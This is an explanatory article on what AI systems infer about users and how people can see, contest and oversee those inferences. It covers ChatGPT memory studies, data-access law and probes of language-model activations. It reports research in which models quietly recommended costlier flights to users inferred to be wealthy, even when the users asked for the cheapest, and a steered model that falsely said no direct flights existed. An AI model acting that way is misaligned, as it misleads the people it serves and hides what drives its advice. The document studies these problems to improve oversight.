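# Overseeing AI systems when people cannot see what was inferred about them

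## What the system infers and what the person can see

Recommender systems, chatbots, emotion-recognition software and brain-computer interfaces all act on conclusions about a person that the person never stated. A recommender system, the software behind a social media feed or a shop's suggestions, uses past clicks to predict what someone will want next. A chatbot adjusts its advice to the user's inferred age, income or expertise. Emotion-recognition software estimates a mood from a face or a voice, and a brain-computer interface turns signals from electrodes into the word or movement that its user seems to intend. Designers and lawmakers often expect the person who supplied the data to approve or correct the result, but that person usually cannot see the conclusion behind it.

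A system goes from data to inference to action. An *inference* is anything the system concludes about a person from their data, whether or not it is written down. The *user model* is everything the system represents about that person. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* Alice asks a chatbot to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. The chatbot can infer her position at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health, though she mentioned none of these. Alice can read her request and the draft that comes back, but she has to guess what the chatbot concluded about her in between.

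Monteiro and colleagues divide the middle of the chain into two hops. The system first extracts facts that the person stated, which chatbot companies call memories, and then derives further conclusions from those facts. The division is useful because people may well accept that a system keeps what they told it and still object to what it concludes from that. In practice, the line between the two blurs quickly. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a user who asked ChatGPT for bands similar to Nirvana. ChatGPT then stored that the user likes Nirvana, which looks like a stated fact but is an inference, since the user could have been shopping for a nephew.

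### Labels, summaries and numbers that nobody has named

In its simplest form, an inference is a stored label, such as "interested in running". Someone at the company wrote the list of possible labels, and the system attaches some of them to each account. Staff can look up a label, count the people who have it, and delete it.

An inference can also be a written summary. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved in its memory, using chat histories that 80 users obtained under European data protection law and gave to the researchers. One entry recorded that the user "has a fear of failure", particularly over big career decisions, and 52% of the entries held psychological information of this sort. ChatGPT created 96% of all the entries without the user asking it to. However, the researchers detected requests by looking for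 words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed some that users phrased differently.

A company can read such a summary as easily as a label, at least one account at a time. The person may see less, since OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in its help pages that the memory summary it shows users may not include every detail or source the memory feature can draw on. The feature has also changed since Dash and colleagues gathered their data. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, the 2026 version selects in the background which details to keep, including ones it inferred, and revises them over time.

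A *latent representation* is an inference that exists only as numbers inside a model, with no human-readable label. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower to a chatbot and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The chatbot gives the rate against the euro. It has treated the user as French somewhere in its computation, but no text or database field records this.

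Feeds increasingly work this way too. The marketing news site PPC Land reported in January 2026 that X had removed every hand-engineered feature from its recommendation system. According to the report, the system now relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which processes each user's history of likes, replies and shares. In a common design for such systems, one network turns that history into a list of numbers u, another turns each post into a list p of the same length, and the system retrieves the posts with the largest product u · p. A runner's u will be close to the p of posts about marathons, but no single number in u means "running", and nobody decided that the system should track it.

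The company can copy or erase the numbers that make up a latent representation, but it cannot tell what they mean without building an instrument to read them. One such instrument is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one attribute from a model's internal numbers. A probe detects only the attribute its builder thought to look for. Researchers with full access to a model face the same limits. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), a study of flight recommendation, had to use probes to recover what the three language models it tested had concluded about a user's preferences.

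The student essay *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) points out that legal rights to access, correct or delete personal data depend on a record that someone can locate, but a model can produce a sensitive inference without storing a record of it. A chatbot with a written memory also builds a latent picture of its user during each conversation, so deleting the line about fear of failure from that memory does not necessarily remove the conclusion.

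### Whose system it is

When a feed, a chatbot or a speech implant works for the person whose data it reads, that person is its *principal*, the one on whose behalf it acts and whose approval or correction should guide it. A lender's scoring system also reads people's data, but it works for the lender, and the applicant is only its subject. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2018) mentions third parties that used Facebook data to decide who was eligible for a loan. Similarly, if an employer ran emotion recognition on call-centre staff, the system would work for the employer, and the staff would be its subjects.

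Who has a reason to fix an error depends heavily on which arrangement holds. A principal who gets bad recommendations wants them to improve and gains nothing by lying about what went wrong. The company wants satisfied users, so it has some reason to listen, though perhaps not to spend much on it.

Lenders and loan applicants have different incentives to correct wrong inferences. If a lender wrongly infers that an applicant is unreliable, it refuses the loan and never finds out that the applicant would have repaid. If it wrongly infers that someone is reliable, it sees the default in its accounts. The lender therefore learns more about the errors that lose it money than about those that harm applicants. Wachter and Mittelstadt add, in a text for the Oxford Internet Institute, that nobody can verify a prediction of future behaviour at the time of the decision, which leaves a refused applicant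 with little evidence to dispute it. Applicants also have reason to dispute an unfavourable inference that is true and to keep quiet about a favourable one that is false, so a lender has some grounds for discounting what they say. A correction box may be enough for a music app, but credit scoring needs evidence that does not rest on the applicant's word.

Many real systems mix the two arrangements. A feed serves both its reader and its advertisers, sometimes with the same inference. Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users how comfortable they would be with various parties using specific inferences about them. On a five-point scale, average comfort was 3.75 for the AI platform itself, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that take actions. These 18 people, most of them daily users, do not represent the public. But the inferences were identical across the three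 questions, so the difference in comfort came entirely from who would use them and for what.

### Why approving the output is a weak check

Suppose a woman asks a travel assistant for a flight to Lisbon and it offers her a 6 a.m. departure for $90. It may have picked the cheap flight because it inferred that she is poor or that she is a student. She likes the price and approves the flight.

Now take an observer who wants to know which of the two the assistant concluded, and who starts at even odds. Her approval depends on the flight, and the flight is the same either way, so

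Pr(approval | assistant thinks "poor") = Pr(approval | assistant thinks "student").

Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is one. The odds are therefore still even after she approves, and after fifty more approvals, as long as either conclusion would have led to each offer. Both conclusions may even be false. She could be a well-paid engineer whose employer caps fares at $100, in which case she has approved an offer based on a mistaken inference.

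A follow-up question can help show whether the assistant has inferred that the user is a student or that she is poor, provided the two inferences lead to different answers. "Do I qualify for any discounts?" would probably work. An assistant that takes her for a student should mention youth fares, while one that takes her for poor might suggest paying in instalments. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant mentions youth fares nine times in ten if it has inferred "student" and one time in ten if it has inferred "poor". If the two inferences were equally likely beforehand, one mention of a youth fare makes the odds nine to one in favour of "student". Choi and colleagues use this idea to measure a model's *revealed belief*, which is what its answers to follow-up questions show it assumes about the user.

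The assistant's reason for choosing the flight matters even if the flight was fine, because the inference can persist after the booking. Next month she may ask the same assistant about credit cards or health insurance, and its advice would differ depending on whether it had inferred that she was poor or a student. The assistant should also stop treating her as a student when she graduates.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* makes the same separation formally. Its assistant recommends one of three flights in each round, sees which one the user preferred, and updates its estimate of the user's tastes. The paper distinguishes the assistant's beliefs (a probability distribution over the user's possible tastes), the rule that turns those beliefs into a choice, and the recommended flight. Many distributions lead to the same recommendation,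 so nobody can work out the distribution from the flight.

There is evidence that something close to the Lisbon case happens with current models. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles or email inboxes of 32 invented users and had each user make the same request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The models chose from a fixed catalogue, so any difference in the average price of their recommendations had to come from what they had read about the user. When it could look up the full profile, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average to wealthy users than to users in financial trouble. Priyanshu and colleagues concede that this could be good service, since richer travellers may want a better seat.

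The price differences were harder to defend when users asked for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for low-income ones, and models rarely disclosed that they had weighed anything against cost. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had much smaller gaps of about $20. The users were synthetic and each exchange lasted a single turn, so the dollar figures can't be assumed to apply to real customers.

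A real customer in that position could notice little, because each user sees only one list of flights, and a list averaging $336 looks ordinary to someone who has not seen the one averaging $128. The researchers found the gap only because they could compare the lists. Users can reduce the gap without knowing about the inference by including a hard price limit in the request, which nearly eliminated it for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The limit constrains what the system does with the inference but does not remove the inference itself. Similar results for different users also do not show that the system has no information about them. GPT-5-nano retrieved the financial information but made little use of it, with a gap of $13 on flights.

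Approval is a better check when the output is the inference itself. Someone with a speech implant who meant to say "water" and sees "waiter" on the screen knows at once that the system misread them.

### Ignorance on both sides

People do not always know the truth, so a system cannot always get it by asking them. But they do have evidence that systems lack. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark for travel assistants, a simulated traveller has preferences that the assistant cannot observe and that the traveller never volunteers, so the assistant can learn them only by asking good questions.

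Monteiro and colleagues ran their own inference tool over participants' exported ChatGPT histories and had the participants rate 215 of the resulting inferences. In one case the tool treated a detail from a job advertisement that the participant had pasted into a chat as a fact about the participant. In another it inferred a lasting habit from a single request. Only the people concerned could have spotted these errors, because the text contained no sign of them.

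However, one participant in the same study said the tool brought out patterns they had not seen when reading the same chat logs, and compared it to a journal. Software may also detect things that a person has not noticed at all. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite the inference of susceptibility to depression from Facebook usage data.

The study's headline figure is that participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but the only test of accuracy was their own opinion. People can accept a false inference because it flatters them or reject a true one because it stings. Scoring an inference properly requires *ground truth*, meaning the fact about the person, and for a mood or an intention there may be no agreed source of it. A person's denial of an inference is strong evidence about some matters, such as what the job advertisement was for, and weaker evidence about others.

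### The tasks of a working check

Three more terms recur in this field. An *explanation* is an account of why a system produced a particular output, and it is *faithful* if it gives the actual cause rather than just a plausible one. *Contestability* is a person's practical ability to dispute an inference or a decision and have it changed. Mittelstadt, in a statement from the Oxford Internet Institute, asked for inferences to be "knowable, contestable and therefore reasonable". *Proxy oversight* is inspection on behalf of the people concerned by a third party such as an auditor, a regulator or a researcher.

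Anyone who wants to build a check on such a system, or to judge whether an existing one works, has these tasks, roughly in order:

1. Obtain the inference, from the company's records or from the model's internal numbers.
2. Decide whether it is right.
3. Get an explanation of how it led to the action, and test whether the explanation is faithful.
4. Contest the inference or the decision.
5. Confirm that the correction changed what the system does.
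6. Bring in an outside inspector for whatever the person cannot see or compare alone.

This order does not always apply. The user of a brain-computer interface has to check and correct it while using it, often within seconds. Every task that relies on the person's own judgement also gets harder if months of using the system have changed what that person wants or notices.

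## Finding out what has been inferred: memories, exports and access requests

People who want to see what an AI system has inferred about them can open its settings pages, download their data, make a legal request, or ask the system. ChatGPT is the most useful case for comparing these routes because researchers have examined what it stored about hundreds of real users, and because OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory in 2026, which changed what some of these routes return.

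### Settings pages

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes that the system wrote during conversations, such as one recording that the user was learning Python. Users could read and delete the notes individually. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that builds a memory from past chats, including material that is not on the list. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the current version, this process is now the foundation of the whole feature.

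Users review the result through a written summary, which The Decoder describes as a profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies, travel and education, with options to correct an entry or stop ChatGPT from mentioning it. In OpenAI's example of an automatic revision, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July changes after the trip to say that they went. This keeps the advice current, but the profile can also change between visits without the user editing it.

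OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary omits some details because they may be less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. The page does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable. Depending on the plan and region, memory can draw on uploaded files and a connected Gmail account as well as chats, so the summary could leave out a considerable amount of material.

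A second display, called Sources, sometimes appears under an answer and lists the chats, notes, files or emails that contributed to it. This is more useful for checking specific advice, though OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. It also doesn't show what ChatGPT inferred from those sources. A user may learn that an old chat about cheap flights influenced a hotel recommendation, but not whether ChatGPT inferred that they were a student or short of money.

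Users can switch back to the older list where that option is available. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user called the change "really disruptive" because they had relied on the saved notes as standing instructions. That is a single complaint, but the loss is easy to understand, because users can check a list line by line and can't tell from a summary which lines were left out.

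ChatGPT has become better at using what it remembers. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 and adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These tests score the answers but do not measure how much of the material behind them a user can find in the summary.

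### Data exports

ChatGPT users can also download a file of their conversations. Until recently this file was better evidence about memory than the settings page, because it recorded how each note came about. When ChatGPT saved a note, it sent a message to an internal tool called "bio", and the export included that message. Dash and colleagues searched the donated files for these messages and traced each one to what the user had typed just before it. They found notes for 65 of the 80 participants.

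Their finding that 52% of the notes held psychological information relies on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It checked each note for seven kinds of mental state. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the model agreed with them 93% of the time on average. The category is broader than it sounds. Desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological notes, and emotions in only 14%.

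The study also reports that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what users had said. The researchers measured this by word overlap, the fraction of a note's words that also occur in the user's text, so the figure looks more like an average overlap than a count of accurate notes. It also depends heavily on what counts as the user's text:

| Text compared with the note | Word overlap |
|---|---|
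| The message that triggered the note | 47% |
| All the user's messages in that conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier notes from that conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus notes from the user's past conversations | 84% |

The last two rows include notes that ChatGPT itself wrote. If ChatGPT recorded something false and later repeated it, the repetition would count as grounded. Word overlap can also miss errors of meaning, since "User is vegetarian" shares most of its words with "my sister is vegetarian".

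A separate, more informative check used GPT-4o to rate how well each note followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings arose because GPT-4o had no access to files the user had uploaded. This suggests that most notes were fair records of the conversation and a minority went beyond it. Neither measure establishes whether the notes were true of the person.

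In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed a larger set of donated exports, with 7,051 memory records from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests such as "remember this" in several languages, allowing for misspellings, and classed 95.36% of the records as automatic. Dash and colleagues used a similar keyword method and found 96% in a mostly European and American sample.

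Zaman and Hoque also report that 41% of the records disclosed health information, but this figure conflicts with their risk scores. They gave 5,760 of the 7,051 records the lowest score, which their scoring guide reserves for text with no personal health data. That leaves at most 1,291 records, or 18%, that could have disclosed any. Details such as age or occupation make up 62% of the supposed disclosures, so the labelling model may have counted them even where nobody was discussing health. Their examples are more persuasive than the total. In one, a question about symptoms became a lasting note that the user has a persistent cough and an evening fever.

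In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella counted 12,112 separate notes, also from 766 users. The matching number of users suggests that both analyses used the same pool of donations, so they do not independently confirm each other. The totals probably differ because Zaman and Hoque grouped notes by conversation. Garimella found signs of an explicit request behind only 0.6% of the notes, compared with 4.64% of records in the keyword search. Keywords can produce false hits, such as when someone asks ChatGPT for code to "store" a value, so the true share of requested notes could be lower than either keyword study reports.

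About 65% of the notes in Garimella's analysis contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But GPT-5, which did the labelling, rated 83% of the users with at least three notes as at medium risk of being identified from their notes in combination. Someone checking the notes about them one at a time could easily miss this risk.

Garimella also found that the memories of 205 users contained identifying details of people who had never used those accounts, such as children's names or a former partner's behaviour. These third parties have no settings page where they could discover this.

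Garimella describes the analysis as a first pass that took a few hours, so the smaller percentages deserve some caution. More seriously, all of these studies describe the older list of notes. Zaman and Hoque add that, to the best of their knowledge, ChatGPT's export no longer contains memory entries. If they are right, the move to narrative profiles also means that outsiders can no longer study the memory through exports.

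### Legal access requests

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to more information than a company chooses to include in its export tool. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation whether it processes their personal data and obtain a copy, normally within a month and free of charge. The organisation must also state its purposes, the recipients and, where possible, how long it will keep the data. For certain automated decisions, it must also give some account of the logic involved, and this duty is the starting point for the right to an explanation.

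EU law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, without mentioning inferences by name, and the EU's Court of Justice has decided case by case what counts. In *YS* (2014), the court held that the legal analysis in a file on a residence application was not itself the applicant's personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A stored label such as "interested in running" or a note about fear of failure looks much more like the examiner's comments than the legal analysis. A company that wanted to withhold an intermediate score could still argue that the score is analysis or that disclosing it would expose a trade secret.

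California's law is more explicit. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other listed kinds of information to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that the right to know covers inferences that a business generates internally, even when it drew them from public sources. The business can protect the trade secrets in its method, but it must justify withholding anything on that ground. The law does not cover an inference that isn't used to build a profile, such as when a shop works out a customer's full postal code only to deliver a parcel.

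European access rights could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package that amends the GDPR and EU rules on cookies, data sharing and AI to cut businesses' compliance costs. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) explains that the Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data and take pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name, out of the GDPR's scope. This would have mattered for inferences because advertising companies often hold profiles under a code, and Article 15 would no longer cover those profiles if they stopped being personal data.

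The member states rejected that part. The Council of the EU announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Rudl reports that it would also let companies train AI on personal data where they have a "legitimate interest", subject to a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

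None of this is law yet. The European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow. The Commission's original text also allowed organisations to refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. If such a rule becomes law, it could affect people who request their files to give to researchers.

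Even under the present rules, an access request rarely returns a latent representation. The files that Dash and colleagues describe contain conversations, ratings of answers and lists of shared chats, all of which somebody typed, clicked or wrote down. A chatbot company normally keeps no labelled copy of the chatbot's latent picture of its user that it could send, and the numbers a recommender system stores would mean nothing to the person who received them.

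Since 2025, California law has stated that personal information can exist inside AI systems capable of outputting it. This helps answer the objection that numbers in a model are not information about anyone, but the law does not specify how a company should turn those numbers into something a person can read.

### Asking the system

OpenAI suggests simply asking ChatGPT what it remembers. A user can ask about a vague line in the summary, and the answer may include details that the summary omits. But the answer is also generated text, and the user has no complete record to check it against. ChatGPT looks for context that seems relevant rather than searching the whole history for every response, so a general question about memory and a specific question about health insurance may bring up different material. An answer that leaves something out is therefore weak evidence that the system does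 not hold it.

Asking a model many times in a controlled way gives better evidence. Dimitri Staufer and Kirsten Morehouse built a browser tool called LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe) that tests what a model associates with a person's name. According to PPC Land (2026), the user enters a name and picks attributes from a list of 50, such as eye colour or native language. The tool then gives the model differently worded sentences about the person and measures how consistently the model completes them with one value rather than others. It reports the leading values with a confidence score, or says it found no meaningful association if the score is below 15%.

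In tests with 303 EU residents, participants judged a little under half of GPT-4o's top guesses about them to be correct, with 94.4% correct for sex or gender and 82.9% for sexual orientation. A model could score well on either by relying on base rates, for example by guessing that everyone is heterosexual. Staufer and Morehouse therefore looked separately at people with less common traits, such as blue eyes, and found that accuracy stayed fairly high. That makes simple majority guessing unlikely, but names may still explain much of the result, because a model that guesses blue eyes for a Swedish-sounding name would often be right without having learned anything about the individual. Participants who thought their name revealed their national background also reported higher accuracy (50.3%) than the others (28.4%).

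LMP2 shows what a model produces from a name alone, based mainly on what it learned in training. It has no access to the notes that ChatGPT's memory keeps in a user's account. Participants mostly reacted calmly and considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation, yet 72% of them would want language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. A data protection lawyer the researchers consulted wanted the tool to record the date, the model version, the exact prompts and how stable each answer was. Anyone who plans to use a chatbot's answer as evidence in a complaint should record the same details.

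### Reconstructing what the system could have inferred

When none of these routes reveals what a system has inferred, a person can try to work out what could be inferred from their data. Monteiro and colleagues ran a tool for this, the Reflective Layer, over exported ChatGPT histories. It links each conclusion it draws to the messages behind it. ChatGPT may never have drawn the same conclusions, but they give people something concrete to react to.

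The 18 participants each rated about 12 inferences, half of which they had picked themselves and half of which the tool had picked for sensitivity. Their main reaction was interest, which averaged 4.33 out of 5, while feeling upset averaged 1.67, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for those they found intrusive but expected. In interviews, 15 participants were troubled by how the system could have known something. One exclaimed, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she read that she might be socially isolated.

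Whether participants accepted an inference did not depend only on its accuracy. They thought 23 of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate were of little use for the system to know. Their comfort also depended on who would receive the inference, and was lower for advertisers and outside services. The subject mattered too. Average comfort with the AI platform itself using an inference was 4.17 for interests but 3.11 for relationships. Some participants wanted to approve each action an outside service took based on an inference. A page that lists inferences without their recipients and uses would therefore leave out much of what these people wanted to decide.

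Most people would do poorly at this reconstruction without a tool. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short synthetic comments and asked which of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or birthplace, a language model could infer from each. Every comment allowed one such inference. Participants identified it 48% of the time, against 40% for random answers on the study's scale. They did best on location and worst on occupation. In one comment, the writer said people showed more respect after the writer turned 30 and was "driving them around". The model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver.

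The participants then learned which attribute was at risk and tried to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Most people paraphrased, which tended to leave the clue in place. Replacing specific details with more general ones worked better. One participant, for example, changed a named Munich palace with a ghostly monarch to a local ghost story about a man. The comments were not the participants' own, and people may judge their own writing differently. But the result gives little reason to expect that users can predict what a chatbot will conclude or prevent it by careful wording.

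### Testing whether the page shows what the system uses

A person looking at any of these pages can ask whether it shows what the system uses or a summary made for display. ChatGPT's older saved notes are close to what the system uses. Garimella explains that the system can add them to the material the model reads before it answers, so a user who reads a note sees a real input, though not what the model concludes from it. By OpenAI's own description, the 2026 summary is closer to one made for display. The question is just as useful for a feed's controls, such as the list of topics Instagram shows its users.

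Where the documentation is unclear, a user can run a small experiment. In ChatGPT, the user could mention a harmless, unusual fact, such as keeping bees, in an ordinary chat, then wait a few days and read the summary. The user then opens two temporary chats, one that uses existing memories and one with the "Unpersonalized" setting, and asks both what to plant along a fence. Temporary chats do not create or update memories, so the questions will not affect what the system stores. Because answers vary, the user should repeat the comparison several times in fresh chats.

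If the personalised chats keep recommending flowers for bees, the unpersonalised ones do not, and the summary never mentions beekeeping, the system is using information that the summary leaves out. Finding no difference between the chats is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT may have stored the beekeeping but not used it to answer a question about a fence.

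## Reading a language model's internal picture of its user

The beekeeping test can show that a chatbot uses information its memory page leaves out, but not what the chatbot concluded from that information. Finding that out requires looking at the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a conversation. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers. An attribute of the user, such as "student", may show up as a pattern across many of them.

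Other researchers had suggested showing such patterns to users. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a working version called TalkTuner and tested it with users. It reads Llama-2-Chat's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status and displays them beside the chat.

### Training the probes

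To train a probe, researchers need conversations with users whose attributes they already know. Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection of real conversations, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900, each with an imaginary user of a given type. In a typical instruction, they asked the model for a chat with a male user and told it to make sure the conversation reflected his gender.

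GPT-4 then read the conversations and guessed the attributes. Its guesses matched the intended label 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. There is no figure for education because GPT-4 could not identify it unless the user stated it. The researchers also dropped a planned non-binary category after finding that the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

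They ran the conversations through Llama-2-Chat, saved the activations at each layer, and trained one probe per label. Each probe is a logistic classifier:

p = σ(x · θ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of 5,120 activations at one token, and θ is a list of 5,120 weights that training adjusts. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, which σ converts into a number p between 0 and 1. If the score for "older adult" is 2, p is 0.88. The weights also define a direction, and the further a conversation's activations lie along it, the more they resemble those from the training conversations with older adults.

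TalkTuner has two sets of probes, which take x from different places. For the *reading probes*, the researchers added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activations at its last word. For the *control probes*, they took the activations at the end of the user's message. The reading probes were slightly more accurate on conversations held back from training. But the added sentence prompts the model to guess an age, which it may not do when someone asks for a recipe.

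The control probes were better at *steering*, which means changing the activations to see whether the answer changes. The researchers added a multiple of a probe's direction v to the activations in ten of the later layers, x′ = x + Nv, with N = 8. For each attribute, they used 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steered towards opposite values such as adolescent and older adult, and had GPT-4 identify which was which. GPT-4 was correct on 93% to 100% of the questions with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes, compared with about 50% for guessing. So the direction that best reveals an attribute does not always affect the answer most.

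Steering could also change the facts the model gave. When asked how to get to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers steered its internal picture of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that no direct flights were available.

### What 19 users found

TalkTuner displays the most likely label for each attribute with a confidence percentage. Users can pin a label, which steers the model with the control probes, and then regenerate the answer. Nineteen people used the system to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan.

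After six turns, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. The sample made this fairly easy, since all 19 participants had a college degree, 17 were under 35, and 11 were women. If the two older participants were under 65, and so also counted as adults, a display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about 86% of the time.

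Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. With eight men and eleven women, the difference could be due to chance, although some of the women also told interviewers they were frustrated at being misread.

Users learned more from the controls. One man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got an eight-day one after setting his socioeconomic status to low. Another participant found that lowering the education level made answers much shorter. Three noticed that answers became longer and more detailed when they pinned the gender to male. One woman was sad to learn that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Pinning may push the model's activations further than an ordinary conversation would, so these effects might not appear in ordinary use, and a real user on a low income might still get a ten-day itinerary.

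The chatbot had also been suggesting dresses to the man who asked about the Maldives. The display listed him as female, which was wrong but explained the suggestions. Chen and colleagues saw this several times. An accuracy score counts such a reading as an error, but it is what someone overseeing the chatbot needs, because it identifies the assumption to correct.

Participants strongly wanted to see what the model assumed about them (6.11 on a seven-point scale), though five found it uncomfortable. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the display was right about them. The display's accuracy is a poor guide to whether to trust the chatbot's answers, since a chatbot can get someone's age right and still give bad travel advice. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre, describes a later version of the prototype that also shows assumptions about race.

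### Does the probe read the user or the words?

Viegas (2024), one of TalkTuner's designers, illustrated the main doubt about it in a talk. If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe classifies the user as wealthy. It may have detected the model's conclusion about the user, or little more than the model's internal representation of the word "Rolls-Royce".

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training a classifier on the same conversations with no language model involved. It used only counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences, and it did about as well as the probes:

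| Attribute | Word counts alone (Garg) | Reading probe (Chen and colleagues) | Control probe (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Garg calls the simple classifier's score a floor and counts only a probe's accuracy above it as evidence that the model computed something. For gender, the floor is eight points below a perfect score, and the reading probe scores two points above the floor. Chen and colleagues had argued that their probes were not simply picking up information in the text, because accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones. That argument looks weak when the probe at the best layer scores barely higher than a classifier that counts words.

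Llama-2-Chat may still have an internal picture of its user. The researchers had asked for conversations that displayed the attribute, so the text itself revealed it, and a probe had little room to improve on that. Steering also showed that these directions affect the model's answers. However, a direction that represents the topics the fictional women talked about, rather than the user's gender, could pass the same test.

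Testing a probe on a different kind of text from its training data gives stronger evidence. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned one model's writing style. Some probes pass this kind of test. Garg cites probes that detect whether a statement is true. After training on number comparisons, they scored 97% on Spanish–English translations, compared with 49% for a word-count classifier.

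Probes for user attributes have transferred poorly from prompts with planted cues to natural conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on 15,000 prompts in which a planted cue about the user preceded an unrelated task. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on more prompts of that kind, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations. Part of the drop may come from a change in what the probes were scored against, because the real users had no labels and the researchers used the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about them instead. But probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 against those answers, so the training data mattered too.

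A display can show a wrong label with high confidence, because the percentage beside the label reflects how cleanly the probe separated its training conversations. That percentage can stay high when a real conversation resembles none of them. A label may also be little more than a default. Holmov and colleagues found that all three models they studied had much the same default picture of the user, as male, European, middle-income and apolitical. Most of these defaults were weak, so a display that showed only the top label would make them look like conclusions about the person.

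### Scoring a reading against what the model assumes

The Maldives traveller's case suggests a better standard for scoring a reading than the user's true attributes. Choi and colleagues, at the AI research lab Transluce, compare the reading with the model's revealed belief, which is the assumption that shows in its answers to follow-up questions. For nationality, they might ask the model where to renew a driving licence. A second model then gives a probability for each value the answer might assume, and the researchers average these probabilities over several answers. If the second model gives "female" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for three answers, the revealed belief is 0.7 for "female".

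They then set two requirements for any method that claims to read the user model:

- *Consistency*: the reading matches the revealed belief.
- *Control*: when someone alters the activations so that the reading changes, the model's behaviour changes to match. If the reading moves from female to male, advice on formal wear should move from dresses to suits.

Consistency alone is not enough because a probe can find information that the model does not use. The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that probes could separate four age groups in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, but the model was poor at acknowledging the user's age or acting on it. A dashboard for such a model could show the right age, but correcting a wrong age might not change the model's answers.

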